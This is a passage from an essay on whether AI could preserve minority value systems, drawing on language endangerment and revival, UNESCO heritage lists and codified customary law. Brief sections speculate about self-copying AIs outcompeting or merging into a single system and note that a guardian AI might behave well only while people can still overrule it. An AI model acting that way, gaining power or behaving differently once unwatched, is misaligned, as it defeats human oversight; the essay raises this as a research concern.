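Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, gives a reason to doubt that simulated arguments would persuade people so easily. He distinguishes learning, which AI can speed up enormously, from becoming, a change in what a person values. Suppose an AI simulated him and reported that, after enough reflection, he would want to maximize a particular crystalline structure. He could believe the report and still not care about crystals. He thinks values change through engagement, experience and practice, which take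 about as long as a human life. A superreflector could therefore read a perfect case for the ancestor and remain unmoved.

That may be too strong, since people sometimes stop eating meat after reading one book, and Torges accepts that an AI could help as a mentor or an artist does. But the more a value depends on practice, the less a superreflector can learn about its appeal without people who already live by it. She is also limited to what the archive contains, and Raz argued that people could never fully write down the practices they live by. How well today's models simulate minority views has to be tested by experiment.

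In a draft that Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few of these visions may turn out to be real advances even though most will be mistaken. An AI that was better than people at searching for moral ideas would weaken this argument for moral diversity, but not the view that diversity is good in itself.

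### A guardian for weak communities

A value system's champions need power to protect it, and the people of the gorge have very little. Forethought notes in *Convergence and Compromise* that a majority can ban something it hardly cares about even if a minority values it highly. It also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. The city could similarly threaten to dry out the riverbed unless the people of the gorge gave up some of their land. A guardian strong enough to forbid such threats and enforce agreements would let the communities bargain more safely. But Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

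In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a minimal state that would stop communities from attacking each other and protect each person's right to leave. People would be free to form communities around their own ideas of a good life, but not to impose those ideas on others. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that the communities need not be libertarian. One could be based on private property and another could be a kibbutz. This framework avoids Habermas's objection to guaranteed survival because the state wouldn't promise that any community would survive.

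The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, whose argument Mark Friedman summarizes in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, doubts that a state could keep to such a list. The state would have to collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and decide how easy it should be to leave a community. Kukathas concludes that a state can "never be merely a framework", because it offers a way of life of its own and can defend it by force. Friedman replies that Nozick was defending an ideal state, so the conduct of actual states doesn't refute him, and that actual anarchies have been violent. This defends Nozick's theory but not a guardian AI, which would be an actual system rather than an ideal one.

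The right to leave also helps some communities more than others. The members of a kibbutz could start again elsewhere with the same rules, but the people of the gorge would lose the river if they left the valley.

### Competition among many AIs

A guardian might also protect values from competition, which can destroy them even if nobody attacks anyone. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year. The other leaves some water for the ancestor and grows by 9%. After 100 years the second AI has 29% of their combined resources, and after 500 years it has about 1%. This might happen much faster among AIs that can copy themselves. Forethought warns that the future could go wrong this way even if nearly everyone had the same moral views, because evolutionary forces, rather than anyone's decision, might determine what happens.

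Biology suggests that competition needn't make everything alike. A great many species of plankton live in fairly uniform water, even though they compete intensely for light. Frequency-dependent selection can help such variety last. In this process, a species loses its advantage as it becomes common, because other species evolve to exploit or resist it. AIs might likewise form coalitions against whichever one was winning. Competition can also reward cooperation, since a group that works together can defeat stronger individuals. Trust, fairness and the punishment of cheats may have spread among people partly for this reason.

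Particular value systems could die out even if values remained diverse overall, just as particular species can die out in a sea that remains full of variety. AIs that cooperate only because they benefit from it would have little reason to include people who had nothing to offer them. A coalition can restrain a leading AI only while that AI is weaker than the others combined.

Competition might end in a single system anyway. Large empires have been hard to run partly because generals and tax collectors served their own interests, whereas an AI could send out copies of itself that shared its goals. Rival AIs might also merge and weight their goals by bargaining power. If the merged AI maximized the weighted sum of shares, as in the simplest objective for the river, a value with a small weight could receive nothing. People might then have to choose between a single system they designed and one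 that emerged from competition. Nobody has seen AIs compete this way long enough to know how likely competition is to end in a single system.

### Who decides which communities count

A guardian that protects communities has to decide what counts as a community. Suppose it uses the logarithmic objective and weights each community equally, so the city, the farms and the gorge each get a third of the disputed water. If it then recognizes the upper and lower farms as separate communities, each of the four gets 25%. The gorge loses a quarter of its water, although its weight relative to each other community hasn't changed. If the guardian instead recognizes the two sides of the gorge's dispute over the clinic as separate communities, the gorge's total rises to 50%. Every group would have a reason to split on paper, so the guardian would have to decide which divisions were real.

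The system would also have to decide what counts as an attack. Nozick's state forbids aggression, but people who regard a river as an ancestor would see draining it as injuring a relative, while those who regard it as a resource would see an ordinary use of water. The system can't enforce the rule without taking a side. States face similar choices when they decide which heritage to list or which customary law to recognize.

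If several authorities overlapped, as Leibo and colleagues recommend, a group that one authority refused to recognize could turn to another. But the city could also look for a friendlier authority, and it could afford more lawyers. As a compromise, one guardian could stop violence and enforce agreements while independent bodies decide which groups count as communities and hear appeals. Someone would still have to make a final decision about the river, but they wouldn't need authority over schools, marriages or funerals.

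### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Surveys could narrow Forethought's thousandfold range for how common superreflectors are, though people may not behave as they say they would. Researchers could test how well an AI reconstructs a value system by giving it a community's older records and asking it to predict recent decisions it hasn't seen. They could also study whether competing AIs form coalitions against a leader. Testing whether a guardian would respect its limits would be harder, because its behaviour while people could still overrule it might not show what it would do later.

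Other disagreements are about values. Someone who cares about a tradition mainly for its moral ideas could accept a superreflector as a substitute if the search worked well enough. But anyone who thinks the people of the gorge should have a continuing say could still object, even if they accepted all of Forethought's estimates. In the first model, what rivals do with their galaxies has no value. A pluralist in Berlin's sense might value some of those projects, and would then get a different result from the same numbers of people.

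Leibo and colleagues would object to sorting the disagreements so neatly. They argue that standards of evidence are social norms that vary between communities, so people may not converge even on questions that look factual. But they accept that better information can resolve some disputes and not others. The elders and the farmers might both trust a gauge of how much water reached the gorge in April, and still disagree about whether a low reading meant that someone had been hurt.

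## What language documentation preserves and what it loses

Linguists have their own measures for judging whether a language is still alive. They have also spent three decades recording languages that were close to dying out, and a few communities have relearned a lost language from old records. Few fields have as much experience with the difference between keeping something in use and keeping a record of it.

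### How linguists tell whether a language is alive

The American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman published the best-known scale of language endangerment in 1991. It has eight levels, and a higher number means a weaker language. At Level 1, people use the language nationwide in government, schools, work and the mass media. At Level 6, all generations speak it and children learn it as their first language. At Level 7, parents know it well enough to talk to their elders but don't teach it to their children, and at Level 8 only grandparents speak it. Fishman thought that transmission from parents to children mattered most. But parents have less reason to teach a language if people stop speaking it at work or in the market, so a language tends to disappear from such settings before it loses its speakers.

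Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, expanded Fishman's scale to 13 levels. They split Level 6 according to whether all parents teach the language or only some do, because a community that is starting to lose its language needs different help from a stable one. They also added two levels below Fishman's last. A language is dormant (Level 9) if nobody has more than a symbolic command of it but an ethnic community still regards it as its own, and extinct (Level 10) if no community does. *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages that Lewis edited, had already adopted this distinction after members of several ethnic groups wrote to object to the word "extinct".

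Lewis and Simons drew up a separate ladder for languages in revival. The table compares the lower levels.

| Level | Language in decline | Language in revival |
|---|---|---|
| 6b | Only some parents pass it on | Some of a third generation of children learn it at home |
| 7 | Parents speak it, but none pass it on | A second generation of children learn it from their parents |
| 8a | Only grandparents actively speak it | Children learn it in the community and in some homes |
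| 8b | Only grandparents or older people know it, and they rarely get to use it | Adults rebuild it for everyday conversation |
| 9 | It is a reminder of heritage | Adults rediscover it as a symbol of identity |

To place a declining language on a vitality scale, linguists look for the youngest generation that speaks it well, while for a reviving language they look for the oldest. A language spoken by twenty grandparents could have the same headcount as one spoken by twenty children, even though the two would be heading in opposite directions.

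An expert group that wrote UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) preferred nine separate factors to a single scale:

1. whether each generation passes the language to the next
2. the number of speakers
3. their share of the whole group
4. the settings in which people use the language
5. its use in new settings, such as broadcasting and the internet
6. materials for teaching and literacy
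7. government policy
8. the community's own attitude
9. the type and quality of documentation

The group graded most of these from 0 to 5 and warned against adding up the grades. It used the ninth factor only to judge how urgently linguists should record a language. The distinction makes sense because documentation and transmission can each exist without the other. Scholars have an enormous dictionary of Akkadian, the language of ancient Babylon, and a huge number of clay tablets written in it, but no child has learned it at home for about two thousand years. Conversely, every child in a valley might speak a language that no one has documented.

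Several of these factors resemble parts of the three-part test for a living value system. The first factor is transmission. The fourth resembles active influence, since a language used only for ritual and festivals gets a 2 no matter how many people attend. The fifth resembles revision, because people who want to discuss software in an old language have to extend it. An AI that held a perfect grammar of every language would by itself improve the grade for documentation, and perhaps for teaching materials.

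### How many languages are in danger, and why

Estimates of the number of endangered languages vary widely. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) classed 37% of 6,511 spoken languages, or about 2,400, as threatened or worse. Of those, 13% had no first-language speakers left. *Language documentation twenty-five years on* (Seifart, Evans and colleagues, 2018) combined three catalogues and counted about 3,660 endangered languages, more than half of all living languages. The University of Cambridge's *Can ancient dead languages save today's endangered languages?* (2025) cites an estimate by Glottolog, an online catalogue, that only 35% of about 7,000 languages are safe, which leaves some 4,500 at risk. A few years of language loss can't explain differences this large. The catalogues sometimes rate the same language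 differently, and Seifart and colleagues needed a rule for choosing between them.

A language dies about every twelve weeks, according to research for the Catalogue of Endangered Languages, not every two weeks as is popularly claimed. Wesley Leonard, a linguist and a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, cites this research in *Refusing "Endangered Languages" Narratives* (2023) but accepts that the crisis is real. Bromham and colleagues project that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years to at least one language a month, and that more than 1,500 languages could disappear by the end of the century.

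News reports of a study in July 2026 put these losses in a longer history. *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* (Gupta, 2026) reports that people may once have used up to ten times as many languages as they do now. *The World Once Had Far More Languages Than It Does Today* (Prada, 2026) dates the peak to between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, before empires and colonization sped up the decline. *A Forgotten Wave of Extinction May Have Erased Thousands of Human Languages* (ScienceAlert, 2026) puts today's total at about 7,500, including sign languages. If the upper estimate is right, tens of thousands of languages have vanished, and most of them presumably left no record.

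To find out what puts a language at risk, Bromham and colleagues tested 51 variables, including population, climate, schooling and law. Related and neighbouring languages tend to share a fate, so the team corrected for both kinds of connection. They chose the variables using part of the data and checked the resulting model on the rest. Their best model explains 34% of the variation in endangerment. Five predictors appeared consistently:

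- **Speakers.** Languages with fewer first-language speakers are more endangered, though many small languages are safe.
- **Neighbours.** Languages that border or overlap with more other languages are *less* endangered.
- **Roads.** Languages in areas with more roads are more endangered.
- **Schooling.** So are languages in countries where people spend more years at school.
- **Endangered neighbours.** A language is at greater risk if others nearby are in danger too.

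*The network nature of language endangerment hotspots* (Lee, Siew and Ng, 2022) found that critically endangered languages tended to lie near one another in a network of 3,423 at-risk languages.

The result for neighbours is the most surprising, because in the mathematical model of language competition, contact alone eventually eliminates one of two languages. But people who live among many small languages often speak several and keep their own. Bromham and colleagues therefore doubt that roads do harm simply by bringing speakers of different languages together. If they did, mountains and rough country should protect languages, and the data show no such effect. Roads may instead do harm by connecting remote communities to towns, commerce and central government. Schooling predicts endangerment much better than national income does, so it isn't just a stand-in for wealth. Countries with a policy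 of minority-language education did not have safer languages overall, perhaps because such policies differ so much. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, treated children's home languages mainly as a bridge to English.

These are correlations, and the data leave out much of the history, including the massacres that Bromham and colleagues mention and the governments that took children from their parents or punished them for speaking their language. Seifart and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States, Canada and Australia have lost 75% of their languages since 1950, compared with less than 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. Still, if the pattern for roads and schools holds for values, an AI that connected every valley to one centre would threaten a valley's values more than a neighbouring valley with different beliefs would, even if the AI forbade nothing.

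### The turn to recording after 1992

In 1992 the journal *Language* published a set of essays on endangered languages. In one, the American linguist Michael Krauss predicted that 90% of languages would be gone or nearly gone by 2100, and warned that linguistics might be remembered as the science that failed to notice its own subject disappearing. Funders took several years to respond. The Volkswagen Foundation began a large documentation programme in 2000, the Arcadia Fund followed in 2002, and two US government agencies set up a joint programme in 2005. Together they have paid for work on more than 500 languages, with some overlap.

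The new field also changed what linguists meant by a record. Earlier fieldworkers aimed for a grammar, a dictionary and a collection of texts. Documentary linguists put recordings first. They film people talking, link each stretch of sound to a transcript, and deposit everything in an archive where others can check it. They disagreed about whether a full grammar could wait. Seifart and colleagues estimate that about 500 more languages now have archived recordings with notes. They also describe discoveries that linguists would otherwise have missed, such as the fourteen tones in a variety of Chatino, spoken in Mexico. Emiliana Cruz, a native speaker with doctoral training, and the linguist Anthony Woodbury did that work.

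Between 35% and 42% of the world's languages remain largely undocumented. Transcribing speech is slow, so archives hold far more recordings than anyone has transcribed or translated. An untranscribed recording of the last fluent speaker may be almost useless to a grandchild who never learned the language.

### Recording a language and saving it

Bernard Perley, an anthropologist from the Maliseet community of Tobique in eastern Canada, objects to the idea that linguists save a language by recording it. In his 2012 essay *Zombie Linguistics*, he called such recordings "zombie voices", neither dead nor alive, because a machine can replay them anywhere but nobody is speaking to anyone. He argued that describing languages as dying or going extinct encourages experts to hurry to record the last speaker and to treat the recording as a rescue.

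*Documenting the Unexpected* (2025) gives an example of how documenting a language can take resources away from teaching it. At a workshop in a reservation school, a language teacher praised the linguist who worked with his community but said he felt torn. The linguist wanted the community to document every occasion on which people used the language. The teacher said that if they spent their time and money recording the elders, they would have none left to teach the children. He then described finding a group of boys at recess playing a Japanese card game that required them to call numbers quickly. They were calling the numbers in their heritage language, faster than he could. No documentation plan would have included that game, yet it shows children putting the language to a new use.

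One teacher's dilemma doesn't show how often recording displaces teaching, but it is a real-world parallel to the optimizer that had to keep ten value systems present and only produced ten records of them.

Dobrin, Austin and Nathan (2009), all fieldworkers themselves, trace the problem in *Dying to be counted* to the way institutions fund documentation. They argue that linguists call each language a unique treasure but then turn languages into commodities that can be compared and exchanged on a common scale. An Australian database scored each language's documentation from 1 to 16, based on its word lists, texts, grammars and recordings. About a third of applicants to one major programme described their expected results by listing sampling rates and file formats. Many linguists could recite the dangers of audio compression but knew little about microphones, which affect recording quality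 most. Dobrin and colleagues point out that some of these questions would be absurd for a major language, such as how many hours of French would be enough.

Relations with communities took the same form. Grant programmes asked for a letter of support from an appropriate representative, even when it was unclear who could speak for the community. In return for people's time, applicants promised primers, CDs and subtitled videos rather than joint work on keeping the language in use. Dobrin and colleagues see similar pressures in international heritage lists.

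They accept that funders with limited money have to compare projects somehow, but they recommend fitting the method to the place. On the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, the linguist Anthony Jukes filmed young people making palm sugar, then showed the film to elderly speakers of Toratan who could no longer walk to the trees, and recorded them describing it. This gave him natural speech about a practice the elders knew well and brought two generations into one film. The method is good, though a funder with a hundred applications would still need a way to choose among them.

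Seifart and colleagues answer the charge of commodification briefly in a footnote, saying that careful study of many sources supports most endangerment ratings. This defends the ratings' accuracy but doesn't address what concerned Dobrin and colleagues more, that even accurate numbers draw attention away from what people need.

The documentary linguists' better reply is what communities have done with archives. At the Breath of Life workshops in California, people whose languages have few or no speakers learn to revive them from old field notes and recordings. Many projects now train local people to do the recording, and one Brazilian scholar wrote his doctoral thesis in both Portuguese and Kaxinawá, the language it describes. The UNESCO group adds that being recorded often helps elderly speakers recover parts of a language they had stopped using, and that nobody can revive an extinct language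 without adequate documentation.

Recording also has to happen before the last fluent speaker dies, whereas a community can open a school a century later if it has something to teach from. That is a strong argument for recording first when the remaining speakers are very old. The argument is weaker when parents still speak the language, because a child who doesn't learn it at five will probably never speak it as easily as one who does.

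Perley himself makes heavy use of records. He and his mother once covered their kitchen table with pages from a nineteenth-century Maliseet dictionary and argued over which words were still in use. The Maliseet singer Jeremy Dutcher based a song on a death chant he found on a wax cylinder in the Canadian Museum of History, and the album with that song won Canada's Polaris Prize in 2018. So the dispute is largely about whether a recording counts as a success before anyone has used it.

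### Languages that people relearned from records

Some communities have relearned a language after its last fluent speakers were gone, which is the best evidence against treating an archive as an end point. Four well-known cases began with very different records.

**Myaamia**, the language of the Miami people, was spoken around what is now Indiana. US agents forced many families from there to Kansas in 1846, and moved some of them to present-day Oklahoma about twenty years later. Federal boarding schools then punished children for speaking Indigenous languages. By the 1960s Myaamia had fallen almost completely out of use. Linguists had told Daryl Baldwin, a Miami man, that the language was extinct, but in the 1990s he helped start a programme to relearn it from historical documents. He worked with the linguist David Costa, who reconstructed a sound system for everyday speech and retranslated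 old stories. Leonard reports that many Miami people use the language today, but gives no number.

**Wampanoag**, a language of south-eastern New England, had gone out of use by the mid-nineteenth century. Two hundred years earlier, Puritan missionaries had translated the Bible into it to convert its speakers. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag linguist, used that Bible and other old texts to rebuild the language with the MIT linguists Kenneth Hale and, later, Norvin Richards. When she couldn't find a word for "dog", she started from *olomus*, the word in the related Maliseet-Passamaquoddy language. The sounds of the two languages correspond in regular ways, so she could replace each sound with its Wampanoag counterpart, which gave her *anum*.

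Kaurna is the language of the plains around Adelaide, in South Australia. Two German missionaries published a grammar in 1840 with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words and some sample sentences. Ivaritji, usually described as the last speaker, died in 1929. Around 1990, Kaurna elders and teachers began to revive the language with the linguist Rob Amery, at first mainly through songs. They had no recordings of fluent speech, so they partly reconstructed the pronunciation from the missionaries' spelling. They also made new numerals from the names Kaurna parents used to give children by order of birth. A small number of people can now hold a conversation in Kaurna, and many more know greetings, songs and speeches of welcome. Amery has argued that records help revival most when they include ordinary conversation and set phrases, which a grammar can easily leave out.

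**Hebrew** is by far the largest success. Around nine million people speak it, millions of them from birth. Children were growing up speaking it decades before the creation of Israel in 1948, after Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and other settlers in Palestine began speaking it at home and teaching in it. The UNESCO group, however, dates its revival to 1948. Modern Hebrew has thousands of new words, and its pronunciation and sentence structure were influenced by the European languages its revivers spoke. Some linguists consider it a hybrid.

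Hebrew is also the weakest of the four cases as evidence about archives, because Jews went on praying, studying, writing letters and composing poetry in it for some 1,700 years after they stopped speaking it at home. Ben-Yehuda's generation could draw on many people who already read Hebrew and on immigrants who needed a common language. The other three communities started with much less, and their results are smaller and harder to count. Lewis and Simons call someone a proficient speaker only if they use a language for full social interaction in a variety of settings, so a person who can only pray and count in Wampanoag is a learner by their standard.

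Critics also complain that revived languages aren't authentic. Shelley DePaul taught Lenape at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, drawing on archival records and what she had learned from elders, and some critics called her Lenape mixed or impure. Living languages change, so a new word for "dog" or new numerals are poor evidence against a revival. If people can coin words and argue about them, the language passes the revision part of the test, which no archive can pass.

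Leonard argues that calling a language "extinct" can obstruct its revival. An extinct species is gone for good, so paying for classes in a language looks pointless to people who believe it is extinct. He prefers to say that Myaamia was sleeping for about thirty years. He argues that a language is something people do, and that they can start doing it again if they have records and the power to use them. Some scholars kept calling Myaamia extinct after Miami people were speaking it again. The word also suggests a natural process, but in this case officials took the land and ran the schools. It also implies that the harm is over, though the families may still be living with it.

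His point about power helps explain which languages come back. In all four cases, a community still thought of the language as its own, which is what separates Level 9 from Level 10. Akkadian has far better records than Kaurna, but it has no such community. The four cases can't show how often revival works, because people write about the successes, and nobody has a list of all the communities that tried to revive a language from records. But they show that a record can keep revival possible for well over a century. In Bernard Williams's terms, Wampanoag remained a real option for people who had never heard it spoken.

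### Where the comparison with values breaks down

People can learn a second language without giving up the first. Leonard stresses that speaking several languages has long been normal in Native North America, and the UNESCO group notes that children can become bilingual without any loss in the official language. Speaking Myaamia at home and English at work involves no contradiction, but value systems can require opposite decisions. A girl in the gorge could learn both the city's language and her grandmother's, but in a severe drought she couldn't support both sending the last water to the city and leaving it in the riverbed.

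The contrast is less sharp in private life. Many Japanese families hold Shinto ceremonies for children and Buddhist funerals, and see no conflict. Languages do compete for school hours and the wording of signs, as they did in Quebec, but a government can often settle these disputes by adding something, such as a court interpreter or a second line on a road sign. An interpreter lets a witness take part in a trial without changing what she says. In the gorge case, an AI that translated the claim about an injured ancestor into litres of water, to compare it with the farmers' claim, would change its meaning.

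A language can also return without the values of the people who spoke it. Many of the people who revived Hebrew were secular, and some strictly religious Jews in Jerusalem objected to their everyday use of the sacred language. Baird took words from the missionaries' Bible without adopting their purpose. Baldwin sees a closer connection, and writes that the language provides the framework for Myaamia thought. But a community that had recovered its grammar would still have to decide which of its ancestors' judgements to accept. Value systems can also survive a change of language, as Irish Catholicism did when most Irish people switched to English.

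Gaps in a record are harder to fill for values than for language. Baird could work out a missing word from related languages because their sounds correspond in regular ways. Values have no such rule, so the people of the gorge could not infer their great-grandparents' view of a clinic from a neighbouring valley's beliefs. They would have to decide for themselves, or accept the guess of whoever kept the archive.

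Suppose people stopped believing in the ancestor, and the great-grandchildren of the last believers learned the river's genealogy from an archive. They could recite it to each other and teach it to their children without anyone's permission, much as Miami families now speak Myaamia. To live by the belief again, they would need water in the spring, but by then the farmers might have planted two generations of orchards that depended on that water.

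## Heritage lists and customary law under central authorities

The great-grandchildren could get water back into the riverbed only if whoever ran the dam agreed, and they might also ask for a promise to protect the belief. Governments and international bodies have for decades made such promises to protect songs, healing rites, inheritance rules and, in New Zealand, a river.

### What UNESCO set out to protect

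In 1989 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on safeguarding folklore. Smeets (2025) recounts in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention* that "safeguarding" then mainly meant documenting and archiving, along with protecting researchers and their work. Critics attacked this approach at a conference in Washington in 1999. The experts who drafted a new treaty over the next four years shifted attention from the recordings to the people who sing, heal or weave.

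The result was the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, printed in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018). It covers practices, knowledge and skills that communities themselves recognize as their heritage. Communities pass this heritage on, and it is "constantly recreated by communities and groups in response to their environment". Safeguarding now means "measures aimed at ensuring the viability of the intangible cultural heritage". These still include documentation, but also teaching and revitalization. The Convention's text therefore provides for transmission and revision, two parts of the three-part test for a living value system, but it doesn't require that a practice influence any decisions. It also excludes practices that conflict with human rights, mutual respect among communities or sustainable development.

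The Convention set up two lists. The Representative List is meant to make heritage more visible, and the Urgent Safeguarding List is for practices in danger. There is also a register of good safeguarding programmes. States nominate practices, and a committee of 24 states decides which ones to list. A state must "endeavour" to involve the community as widely as possible, but a community can't nominate its own practice.

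Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026) reports that the lists now hold 903 practices in 161 countries. In December 2026, UNESCO's committee added only three practices to the list of those in need of urgent safeguarding. It added 56 to the Representative List, including Chinese cuisine, which is in little danger of dying out.

Leaving nominations to states affects what a listing means. Smith, in *Intangible Heritage*, reports the legal scholar Lucas Lixinski's analysis of Tibetan opera, which China placed on the Representative List in 2009. Lixinski thought the listing could be seen as a gesture of inclusion, or as a way for the central government to take charge of a Tibetan art form, present it as part of a larger Chinese identity and weaken Tibetans' political claims. The opera could flourish under either interpretation, so a count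 of performances wouldn't show which is right.

### Practices that become displays

The American scholar Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett made a more general criticism in *Theorizing Heritage* (1995), before the Convention existed. She argued that heritage gives ways of life that can no longer support themselves "a second life as exhibits of themselves". She had worked among Hasidic Jews who disliked the idea of anyone studying their Purim plays as folklore, which they saw as a form of unbelief. A visitor to the gorge who admired the greeting to the river as a charming custom would make the same mistake.

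In a 2004 essay, *Intangible heritage as metacultural production*, she applied the argument to UNESCO's new lists. A "metacultural" activity is about a culture rather than simply part of it. She argued that heritage programmes "change the relationship of people to what they do", even when the songs and steps stay the same.

The Icelandic folklorist Valdimar Hafstein argues in *Intangible Heritage as a Festival; or, Folklorization Revisited* (2018) that safeguarding creates committees, associations and action plans, which take over responsibilities that many people used to share. These bodies tend to organize festivals, which run on timetables. In one of his examples, shamans from Cheju Island in South Korea had to cut a ritual to twenty minutes for an event, which one of them compared to reducing *Romeo and Juliet* to "Oh Romeo!" and "Oh Juliet!". In another, organizers recreated the main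 square of Marrakech in a Paris park, but tax rules prevented the herbalists from selling their herbs, so they pretended to sell them to onlookers.

His most detailed case is Vimbuza, a healing rite of the Tumbuka people in northern Malawi. The word refers to both an illness, which people attribute to spirits, and its treatment. Healers may house a patient for weeks or months. During the rite, women sing and clap around the patient, who dances to drums until the spirits let go. This takes from two hours to more than twelve, depending on the number of spirits.

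UNESCO added Vimbuza to the Representative List in 2008. The folklorist Lisa Gilman, whose fieldwork Hafstein draws on, found that officials in Malawi's culture ministry seem to have chosen it mainly because researchers had already documented it well, which made the application easier. The healers mostly regarded it as medicine rather than heritage, and several told her that any government interest should come through the health ministry.

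The safeguarding plan included a book, a museum exhibit, an inventory of practitioners and regular dance festivals. Healers and dancers also formed an association with a code of conduct. Nobody is possessed or healed on the festival stage, so the dance can fit a standard time slot. Some of the people most pleased with the listing were doctors and fundamentalist Christians who opposed the healing. They were happy to honour the dance as Malawian culture if that separated it from the healing ritual.

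Hafstein calls safeguarding the greatest threat to Vimbuza's vitality, but his evidence does not support so strong a claim. UNESCO describes the rite as still practised in rural areas and opposed by churches and modern medicine, and Hafstein gives no count of healing sessions before and after the listing. Gilman's fieldwork does show that the state supported a performance that heals nobody. The value system in which spirits cause illness and dancing cures it is represented on a heritage list but has gained no influence over how Malawi provides health care.

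### Anxiety about loss

UNESCO's concern for dying traditions may encourage outsiders to take charge of them. *Intangible heritage, from safeguarding anxiety to sustainable futures* (Alivizatou, 2023) describes a "safeguarding anxiety", a fear of cultural loss and sameness that helped governments agree on the Convention. As a UNESCO intern, Alivizatou checked that candidates for an earlier list were endangered enough to qualify. Hafstein notes that officials sometimes had to invent threats for popular festivals. According to its file, Mexico's Day of the Dead faced no major threat but could easily lose its significance. The file included a promise of better legal protection.

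Alivizatou quotes Hafstein's conclusion that safeguarding is "dispossession by another name", because it asks local people to hand control of their practices to experts, councils and administrators. Chérif Khaznadar, a French heritage specialist, made a similar complaint in *The First ICH-Researchers Forum* (2012), a report from IRCI, a research centre in Japan. He said that a listed practice comes to belong to all humanity, while the community must still look after it and answer to the world for how it does so.

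Official doctrine allows much more change than this suggests. Gryffroy (2019), in *Safeguarding and enhancing intangible cultural heritage in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, says the aim is to let practices evolve rather than rigidly entrench them. UNESCO adopted ethical principles on respecting communities in 2015, and Alivizatou sees a move away from the early anxiety. But participants at the 2012 forum observed that management structures often make practices more fixed, regardless of the treaty's wording. An association with a code of conduct has to decide what counts as misconduct, and people compiling an inventory have to describe each practice they list.

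Recognition can also give a community influence. At the same forum, the Estonian scholar Kristin Kuutma described how the singing of the Seto people gained international recognition and helped Seto communities find a voice in national politics. But the recognition also led people to see the singing as a collective tradition and pay less attention to individual lead singers. The Seto seem to have gained some power over other matters by displaying their culture, a benefit that critics of such display tend to overlook.

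Anxiety about loss is sometimes justified. Bortolotto (2025) points out in *Will Heritage Save Us?* that a living practice, once lost, can never be performed again, whereas a ruin is what remains of a loss that has already happened. When only a few old people can still teach a song, choosing to wait risks losing it.

### A song that found new teachers

Xoan singing, from Phú Thọ province in northern Vietnam, was in that position. People traditionally perform it in temples and communal houses during the first two months of the lunar year. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Nghệ An, the four Xoan groups had about 100 members in 2009, more than half of them over 60. Of the 31 oldest artists, aged 80 to 104, only seven could still perform and teach the old melodies.

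UNESCO put Xoan on its urgent list in 2011. VietnamPlus' *Xoan singing has been saved* reports that in 2013 the province drew up a project worth 165 billion dong, or about $7.85 million. The project paid for training, festivals, publications and documentaries, among other things, according to China Daily (2017). By 2017 the groups had nearly 200 members, with an average age of 35, and 62 newly trained people could teach. The province also had 33 wider Xoan clubs, up from 13. That December, UNESCO moved Xoan to the Representative List, the first time it had transferred a practice from one list to the other.

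The falling age is the most encouraging figure, because it means younger people have joined the groups. The comparison between seven teachers and 62 is inexact, because the first number covers only the oldest artists and the second covers new trainees. The listing also came with a large budget, so we can't use these figures to separate the effect of UNESCO's recognition from that of the money. Hafstein mentions a similar rise in Ca trù singing, another Vietnamese tradition, from 20 clubs to 60, but this figure comes from the Vietnamese government's own report.

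Xoan's recovery has included performances for display. Báo Phú Thọ's *Keeping the flame of Xoan singing alive in the flow of development* shows one opening a festival and tourism week in 2025. A festival probably harms a song less than it harms a cure, because a song on a stage is still a song. We can't tell from the membership figures whether the young singers think of what they do in the temple as worship, performance or both.

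### How custom became a code

Unlike most practices on UNESCO's lists, customary law settles disputes. It can determine who inherits a house, who becomes chief and what a family owes for an injury. This makes it the closest human parallel to an AI that decides cases using values it has learned from communities.

Before colonial rule, people in much of southern Africa took disputes to a gathering where elders and relatives argued about what was proper and sought a settlement. Rules could change as people gradually stopped relying on them. British officials who governed through chiefs wanted rules that a magistrate could look up. They asked chiefs and senior men what the custom was, translated the answers into English legal terms such as "heir" and "minor", and enforced the result. In Natal, for example, families used to negotiate how many cattle a groom's family would give the bride's. In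 1869 the colonial government limited the number to ten for a commoner's daughter. In 1891 it gave legal force to a written code of custom that treated women as minors for life.

Recording and codifying custom changed it in several ways, even where officials accurately recorded what they heard. They mostly heard from older men. The historian Martin Chanock argued in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), a study of what are now Malawi and Zambia, that such men presented as ancient custom rules that restored their control over women and younger men, which wage labour was weakening. Translation could separate a right from its duties, because an "heir" in English law can take the property and owe the family nothing. Once a rule was in a code, the people who lived by it could no longer change it by behaving differently and had to persuade a legislature in which they had no seats.

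Written codes let people find out in advance what a magistrate would decide, and a written rule might protect a widow from a chief who invented his own. But families often went on settling matters in their own way, so two versions of custom developed, one that officials enforced and another that people used.

### Bhe and the two customary laws

South Africa's 1996 Constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the Constitution. Judges therefore had to decide which version of custom to apply. The Constitutional Court considered this question in *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004). A man had died without a will, leaving his partner and their two young daughters in an informal home in Khayelitsha, near Cape Town. Under apartheid-era legislation and the customary rule of male primogeniture, which favours the senior male relative, the heir was the man's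 father, who intended to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

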